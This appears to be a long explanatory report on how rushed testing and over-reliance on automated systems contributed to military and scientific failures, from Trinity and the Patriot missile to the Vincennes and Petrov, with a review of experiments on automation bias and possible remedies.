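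Everyone known to have checked the calculation before Trinity was working on the bomb. AI Impacts concludes that a small number of scientists and officials probably made the decision. Some officials did hear of the question, since one scientist complained that it had got into a document sent to Washington and kept coming back. The public did not hear of it, in the United States or elsewhere. Kent argues that society should agree on an acceptable limit for risks of this kind well before the experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

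People now cite the episode in arguments about AI. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a 2026 petition that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway, and he feared that competition with China would lead to similar risks. The forum post replies that the scientists had ruled out ignition before the test. The post is closer to the truth, since Bethe and Konopinski did the calculations and found a large safety margin. But their confidence depended on a theory that nobody had checked by experiment, and even a small chance of error matters when the harm would be total and irreversible.

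### When the experts were wrong

Los Alamos did make a large error nine years later, when it underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb it exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says scientists predicted 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

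Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the usual explanation that the designers counted on the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel but overlooked the energy they would get from the lithium-7. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put one route by which it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, at about a seventh of the modern figure for the whole process. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 turned out to have added little to the yield, and the rival laboratory at Livermore got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme pressure. They think the real cause may never be known, because the designers were moving so fast that they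 left few records of how they resolved the discrepancy.

For 70 years, then, people accepted an explanation based on a real gap in knowledge, but apparently not the gap that mattered. Haste was at least the reason the records were missing.

On paper, an error as large as Bravo's would have exceeded the 1.6 margin in LA-602. Ignition would still have been impossible, because the bomb was also far too weak to heat enough air. The Bravo forecast was a best guess with no second safeguard of this kind. When nobody can run a safe test, a calculation deserves more trust if its conclusion would still hold after a large mistake in any one part.

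### What the careful projects had in common

Fast feedback made testing worth the time. Tuve's group could fire a fuze and see the result within seconds, and Trinity settled the main question about implosion at once. Penicillin showed its effect on dying patients within days. The harm from fallout could not be measured as quickly, because radiation can take years to cause cancer.

Both projects also had expert critics whose findings reached the person in charge. Oppenheimer acted on Segrè's measurements immediately, even though they ended a design Los Alamos had been counting on. Submariners, by contrast, had to wait for an admiral to overrule the Bureau of Ordnance. Doubt was acceptable at Los Alamos, where the physicist Norman Ramsey reportedly bet that Trinity would produce no explosion.

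The sponsors also had a great deal to lose. Groves could not risk dropping a dud on Japan, and the Navy needed the fuze to protect its ships. But bad torpedoes hurt the Navy too, so a sponsor's interest in success is not enough to ensure careful testing. The Bureau's officials judged the torpedo from shore, and when they were wrong, crews at sea suffered the consequences. Tuve, by contrast, made his laboratory answerable for what happened in battle.

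Money also made careful testing easier. The Manhattan Project could afford to develop two types of bomb at once and detonate one as a test, and Tuve told his staff to save time, not money. Projects with less money may have to choose between testing and speed. We also cannot tell from two successes which of these conditions mattered most, since other projects may have had all of them and failed.

None of the conditions did much to protect people outside the projects. Ranchers in New Mexico and islanders in the Pacific had no expert on the projects to speak for them, and a bomb could meet all of its sponsor's goals and still harm them.

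## How did air defence crews come to trust automatic systems too much?

Crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile since the 1980s, had much poorer feedback than the designers of the proximity fuze, who could see within seconds whether a shell had burst in the right place. In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews fired at Iraqi missiles and saw explosions in the sky, but the Army did not record enough data to know how many missiles they had stopped. The Army still took the war as proof that the Patriot worked, and taught later crews to trust it. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

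### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a van from which the crew controls them. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the radar sends out pulses that bounce off objects in the sky. Several echoes from one object form a track, which gives its height, speed and direction. The computer uses these to classify the object, for example as an aircraft or as a ballistic missile, which climbs high and then falls on its target. The computer also predicts where the object should appear next and processes only the echoes from that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats the classification as confirmed.

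The crew tells the computer in advance which kinds of object to fire at. In manual mode, an operator decides on each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires at any object of those kinds that comes within range, and the crew's task is to watch the screens and stop any launch that looks wrong. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls this job "supervisory control". To do it well, operators have to know when the computer is likely to be wrong, and they may have only seconds to act.

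Crews also use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). It sends a coded radio signal, and a device on each friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. If an aircraft doesn't reply, it may be hostile, or the equipment at either end may be broken.

### A weapon for aircraft, used against missiles

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In 1991 the Army used the Patriot for the first time against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. Batteries stayed in place around airfields, ports and cities, and some ran for days without a break.

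Programmers in Alabama changed the Army system's software repeatedly between August 1990 and February 1991, including six times during the fighting. Each new version put a battery out of action for an hour or two while the crew installed it.

This haste was reasonable. Scuds were already falling, and if a Patriot missed one, the people below were little worse off than if they had had no Patriot. But the Army was now running the system faster, longer and with newer software than anyone had tested, so it badly needed to know how the batteries were performing. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders refused to use them because they thought a recorder might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them on the batteries they controlled.

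### The clock error

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would be, it converted that count to seconds by multiplying by 0.1. Computers work in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had room for only 24 binary digits and dropped the rest, so its value for 0.1 was too small by about 0.000000095.

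After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The prediction depends on the interval between two radar echoes, so a steady error like this would have cancelled out if it had affected both times equally. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers adapting the software for fast missiles had added a more accurate way to convert the time, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole error remained.

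A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. The first three columns of the table come from GAO, and the last is calculated from the Israeli finding that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
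| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, the missile is at its edge and the system loses it. The distances imply that the Scud was flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO quotes elsewhere, the gate would have shifted by about 575 metres after 100 hours, still roughly four times the limit.

### A warning without a number

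The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office on 11 February 1991. Officials thought the Israelis' experience was unusual, because they assumed other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They confirmed the error anyway and released corrected software on 16 February.

Crews could reset a battery's clock to zero without waiting for the new software by switching the battery off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. Officials could have worked this out with one multiplication, since a gate that shifts by 20 per cent in 8 hours shifts by 50 per cent in 20. They did not, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

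On 25 February a Scud hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery assigned to protect the air base there had been running for more than 100 hours and did not fire. The corrected software arrived the next day. Programmers had written it in five days, but the Army took ten to deliver it because officials had to arrange wartime air and ground transport.

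The crew had little chance of noticing the clock error, because the battery ignored echoes from outside the range gate, including the ones that would have shown the missile. The mistaken trust was mainly the project office's. It relied on an assumption about how crews used their batteries when it could have asked them.

### How many Scuds did the Patriot stop?

Even with the new software, the battery might have missed. The Patriot's project manager put its success rate against Scuds at 70 per cent, but GAO told Congress in April 1992 that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it. That September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it, in only about 9 per cent of cases. In another 16 per cent the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had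 come close.

Nobody could tell whether the Patriot had missed the other 75 per cent, because the Army had not collected the data. The Army's assessment came from nine officials at the project office and related bodies, who relied partly on the condition of the Scuds that fell. But some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight and landed as duds. To find out what difference the Patriots had made, the officials needed to compare the Scuds that Patriots had engaged with those they had not.

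Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, went further and argued that the Patriot had not destroyed a single Scud warhead. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) notes that he relied heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews. Television footage can show a warhead exploding on the ground, but it is poor for measuring a near miss because a Scud moves about 67 metres between frames at 30 frames a second.

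So the true success rate could have been very low or fairly high. The Army believed the high figure without good evidence, and that was what mattered for its later decisions.

### What the Army taught its crews

According to Hawley, the culture among Patriot units after 1991 emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users continued to believe that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

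Army testers had evidence that the software could put objects in the wrong class, because it had done so in a series of operational tests. Later versions did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. When tests revealed human problems, evaluators tended to call them training issues to fix later, and most stayed unfixed.

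The operators' job had gradually changed. Crews controlled the early Patriot much as earlier crews had controlled older missiles. With each upgrade the computer did more, and the crew dealt with whatever the computer could not handle. Nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were or how to prepare people for them. Crews still practised fixed drills, which made them fast at routine work but gave them little experience of confusing situations. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

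In 2004 Hawley's group at the Army Research Laboratory investigated how this had led to the previous year's shootdowns. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, had asked for the study because the operators' "absolute trust in automation" worried him. The group diagnosed automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. But Hawley holds the people who designed the system, wrote the procedures and ran the training mostly responsible, because the operators largely did what the Army had taught them.

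Hawley also criticises his own profession in the report. Human-factors specialists had been assessing the Patriot for 20 years, but he found no mention in their reports of the problem of supervising an automatic system. Specialists elsewhere had widely discussed failures of such supervision, including the 1988 case in which the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley's candour makes the report more convincing, but Vane had asked him for a study of human performance, so he was always likely to find human causes.

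### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

For the invasion of Iraq, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units and its allies deployed another 22. They were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In March 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, and the battery shot the aircraft down, killing both men on board. In April another Patriot battery's computer classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the battery shot it down, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

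American batteries engaged only 11 targets in the campaign. Nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were fratricide, the military term for an attack on one's own side or its allies.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined the shootdowns and published a short summary of its classified report. The Board warns in the summary that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. The first problem it lists is IFF, which "performed very poorly". The armed forces had seen this in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The Board also found that air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, it judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was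 a poor match for this war. The design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the coalition faced nine missiles and flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights.

### Why a tiny error rate mattered

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose the computer recognises every enemy missile but also mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every missile, the crew will get about four false alarms for each real one.

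More generally, let N be the number of friendly aircraft for each missile, s the share of missiles that the computer recognises, and f the share of friendly aircraft that it mistakes for missiles. Then

chance that an alarm is real = s/(s + Nf)

When N is 4,000 and s is 1, the computer must misidentify fewer than one in 4,000 friendly aircraft for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong. For alarms to be right 99 per cent of the time, it must misidentify fewer than one in about 400,000.

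The real Patriots did much better than the invented one. They made two mistakes in 41,000 sorties, so they handled 99.995 per cent of friendly flights correctly. But there were about 4,600 sorties for each missile, so the formula still gives only an 82 per cent chance (nine in eleven) that a target identified as a missile really was one. Their error rate per sighting was lower still, because several batteries could detect the same flight. The Board puts the number of possible sightings in the millions.

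Crews could not have learned this from experience. Of about 60 fire units in the war, at most two shot down a friendly aircraft. The rest went through a month of combat in which trusting the computer never led them to hit one.

### The case for automatic fire

The same computer would deserve far more trust in a different battle. If an enemy launched 100 missiles while 100 friendly aircraft were in the air, N would be 1, and even the invented computer's alarms would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. With so many missiles arriving at once, operators who approved each launch separately would probably let some through. The Board thinks an automatic design is needed for this kind of attack.

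The Patriots also did their main job, engaging all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused injury or damage. These missiles were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight. But enough other sensors observed the engagements to confirm the results, so the Board has much better evidence for calling the missile defence "a substantial success" than the Army had in 1991.

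Firing on a doubtful alarm can be the right choice. Suppose an interceptor always hits, and its target is either a missile that would kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. By the earlier reasoning about evidence thresholds, the battery should fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above 2/(2 + 28), or about 7 per cent. At one chance in five, holding fire would lead to 5.6 deaths on average, and firing would lead to 1.6. However, most missiles do not hit a full barracks. If an average missile killed one person, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent, and firing at one chance in five would be a mistake.

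Letting the Patriot fire quickly was not obviously wrong. Failing to take simple steps that would have made each alarm more reliable is much harder to defend. The armed forces could have repaired the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, and told crews which mistakes the computer had made in tests. None of these steps would have slowed the response to a real missile much.

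The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agreed, but when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, he found that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to let the software go ahead on the promise of later repairs. The Army's independent evaluator had the authority to demand a plan for fixing faulty equipment, but not faulty training.

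### The Navy shoots down its own jet

More human control does not prevent friendly fire if the people in control have bad information. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile hit one jet just after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

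The Navy published its investigation a year later. The investigators concluded that the ship's captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night, and the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile.

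Several sources of information had failed at once. The data link that lets ships and aircraft share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was also having trouble. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working, and the people on watch did not know it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so the returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

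Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators' explanation, "expectation and false belief" that the data link and IFF were working. That belief matters because failure to answer an IFF signal is evidence that a contact is hostile only if the equipment works. Suppose a contact is ten times as likely to be friendly as hostile, and it does not answer. If the equipment works and only one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, the silence raises the chance that the contact is hostile from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. If the equipment is broken, no aircraft answers, so the chance stays at 9 per cent.

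The crew therefore trusted a machine too much, as the Patriot crews had, but this machine identified aircraft, and a person decided to fire. The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the software of Aegis, the automated combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention any of these technical faults. The causes it gives are too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group, and a crew that did not do enough to challenge its captain's mistakes.

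Good evidence supports that explanation too. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the cruiser had spent only seven with the rest of the group, and it took no part in planning that day's air strikes. A member of the group's staff told investigators that their joint training had been a list of exercises to get through, with no time to repeat one that had gone badly. After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from unreliable equipment and an unpractised crew. Either problem might have been tolerable by itself, but a crew needs its training most when equipment fails, and this crew had too little.

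### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

On the night of 1 March 2026, two days into the American war with Iran, Kuwait's forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American operations in the Middle East. Its *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), published the next day, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Because Kuwait owns Patriots, the loss of three jets at once might easily suggest that another automatic battery was responsible.

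Press reports soon pointed to a pilot instead. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* article in which three people familiar with the first reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* says the jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were crossing into Kuwait, but The War Zone could not confirm the story. Air Data News thought the visible damage was consistent with a missile strike from behind, which fits an attack by another aircraft but does not prove it.

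In June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base, and that their intrusion had caused the confusion. Binnie reports the interview in *Iran conflict 2026*, for the defence publisher Janes. The pilots had an obvious reason to claim credit, though CENTCOM had also mentioned Iranian aircraft. If their story is true, the Kuwaiti pilot was looking for enemy jets among friendly ones, which is harder than telling a jet from a drone.

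The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists the three F-15Es among 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged in the war, and gives the cause only as friendly fire. On the available evidence, a person probably fired the missiles. There is no public information on how far his radar, his IFF or a ground controller misled him, so the case cannot be used as evidence for or against automation.

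In the latest loss, on 4 December 2026, an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles at ships in the area. CENTCOM has not said whether a missile hit the F-16, or how the other crew came to target it.

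## Why do people defer to machines under time pressure?

The Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the computer, but people rely too much on machines even when nobody has encouraged them to. Psychologists have reproduced this automation bias in the laboratory with students who knew the machine was sometimes wrong. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. One of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, of a Navy F/A-18, was a commission error. The operator approved the shot "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a study quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

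### The simulated flights

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges never were.

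Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.2. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, although a glance at the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong.

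On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so overrating it does not explain why they deferred to it. But students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Skitka's averages imply that the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. It was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88. That ratio is easy to exceed if an ordinary mistake means reporting a position late and following a wrong instruction means shooting down a friendly aircraft.

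### Why attention fades

The more reliable a machine is, the less often a check finds an error. Suppose each check takes five seconds. If the machine is wrong once in 20 times, an operator finds an error for every 100 seconds of checking. If it is wrong once in 10,000 times, finding one error takes about 14 hours, during which other work suffers. Operators can therefore have good reason to check a reliable machine less often, although the students in Skitka's study checked too little.

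Competing tasks make this worse. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), finds that people monitor machines poorly when they also have manual tasks that need their attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, forty people flew a simulator while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose system alternated between higher and lower reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures well in either case.

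Operators can learn to be more careful from a machine's mistakes, but only if they notice them. They can tell that an alarm was false when nothing happens, but they may never find out about a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that in earlier research, misses and false alarms affected people's use of an aid unequally. They used a simulated task of avoiding drone collisions to test whether this is because one kind of error is more noticeable or because it damages trust more.

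### What time pressure does

Time pressure can be a good reason to rely on a machine. Suppose an operator is right 90 per cent of the time with a minute to think but only 60 per cent of the time with seven seconds, and the machine is right 80 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, the operator should overrule the machine if they have a minute and defer to it if they have seven seconds. People in a hurry would therefore defer more even if they had no bias, and more of the machine's errors would go uncorrected.

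Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied deference in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had ten rounds in which they were given seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which could be wrong, and were told it came from an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

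Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. They estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. The last figure rests on few people, however, since half of the participants scored below 0.2 on a scale where the highest score was 0.86.

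Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. In practice, with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, only slightly better than tossing a coin, so they had little reason to prefer their own judgment.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the seven-second rounds also hid more of the aircraft. In these rounds people changed their answers more often, by 3.5 percentage points after advice from the AI and 4.1 points after advice from a human. The added difficulty apparently made people defer more to any adviser, not to machines in particular. Skitka's results do not isolate the effect of time pressure either, because her students had the same time limits with and without the aid. The experiments give much stronger evidence that people over-rely on machines than that time pressure is the cause.

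Horowitz and Kahn also told some participants that the AI had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that its testing and training were still under way. People changed their answers only 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI was described as tested. Telling users that a system has been fielded before it is proven may do little to make them cautious.

### Experts and language models

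Expertise gives some protection against deferring to machines. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no errors. The trial had no group without AI and did not vary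 the time limit, so it does not show how well the doctors would have done alone or whether time pressure affected their reliance on the advice. The doctors might also have checked more carefully if a real patient had been at risk.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew might have held their fire if they had relied more on the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain, William Rogers, that the plane was a descending F-14 fighter.

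The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) explains how the crew probably came to mistake the airliner for a fighter. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. An operator selected it on his screen, but the equipment that read identification codes did not follow it automatically. For about 90 seconds the equipment kept listening at the airport, where it could have picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator took that code for the airliner's.

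The investigators never fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. Navy medical experts suggested that the man who made them had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". He might also have read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, instead of its altitude.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, gives another explanation. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131 to match the one used by a nearby frigate, the *Sides*. The number 4474 went to a distant American jet that was descending to land on a carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The timeline in the 1988 report fits this account, since it shows one operator briefly called up 4474, a contact 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. *The Vicennes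 incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines this confusion as a possible cause.

Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so he depended on what his crew told him. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

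The Navy had little experience of Aegis in battle, but the radar data were accurate. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft. The crew needed to rely on Aegis for the altitude and on their own judgment for the type of aircraft, and they got both wrong.

Crowe thought these mistakes probably did not change the outcome, because Rogers would have treated any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile. He may be right, but he was defending the Navy's conduct, and he had told the press that the *Vincennes* was in international waters when it had entered Iranian waters.

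People outside the ship did trust the machine too much, though indirectly. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed to the shot, had no live data of his own, and the investigation lists his confidence in Aegis among his reasons. David Carlson, who commanded the *Sides*, correctly judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed the *Vincennes* had a better picture. Their confidence in Aegis was justified, but they were relying on the crew's account of what it showed.

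### The Soviet false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a satellite reported five missile launches from the United States. He said in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". He still reported it as a false alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess. The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

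Petrov knew far more about the system's weaknesses than most operators would. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most of his time improving its software, and that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Forden and his co-authors report that Petrov thought officials had rushed flawed equipment into use. Petrov also expected a real American attack to involve many more than five missiles.

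Petrov's other reason was weaker. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes later than a satellite could. Even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for the first few minutes.

He later put the odds at 50-50, but he could have been more confident that the alarm was false. Suppose a new warning system gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 100. About 99 per cent of its alarms will then be false, whatever reliability the screen displays.

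The danger was probably smaller than in the popular story. At least three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the warning, and the Soviets apparently planned to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on their soil before launching. Chatham House notes that a confirmed alarm could still have led to a preliminary command that made the forces ready to launch.

Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a machine's warning under extreme time pressure. It is weak evidence of how often people do so, because he is famous for having guessed right. He believed that any of his colleagues would have passed the warning on.

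### Which remedies work?

Some direct evidence supports teaching people about automation bias. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulator, some alone and some in pairs. Those who had learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events the aid failed to announce. Neither ordering students to check every instruction nor displaying "Verify" beside each one helped significantly. The students flew straight after their training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

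Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since her training reduced commission errors by only a third. The doctors in Pakistan also made mistakes despite their course. Petrov's knowledge was more specific. He knew the faults of the system he was using, whereas the Patriot crews' training had not taught them the faults of theirs.

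Showing people an accurate estimate of the machine's uncertainty can help. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, with an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw a constantly updated estimate of its confidence, and they stalled less often and were more likely to try a different response when their first one failed. This is good evidence, but it comes from one small experiment.

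*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) proposes standard rules for how military AI displays its confidence. Troops could, for example, act immediately on a high-confidence identification, have a person review a medium one, and gather more information on a low one. The Soviet false alarm shows the risk, because its warning was marked "highest" and would have called for immediate action under this rule. Someone has to test whether a machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and wartime haste can cut that testing short.

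The evidence on whether personal accountability reduces errors is mixed. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

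Accountability could even make people defer more, if they have to justify overruling the machine but not obeying it. Petrov said nobody would have criticised him for passing the warning on. After he rejected it, he was reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook.

Adding a second person does not reliably prevent errors. In Skitka's study, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the false report that the aircraft was descending, though they may not have reached that view on their own. Carlson had independent evidence but did not share it.

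Reducing the checker's workload is more promising, since people in the 1993 experiment monitored well when it was their only task. On the *Vincennes*, the officer advising Rogers on air threats also had to handle radio messages to headquarters. The investigators concluded that his extra duties had made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently, and recommended giving the radio job to someone else.

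## What rules followed these failures, and have they lasted?

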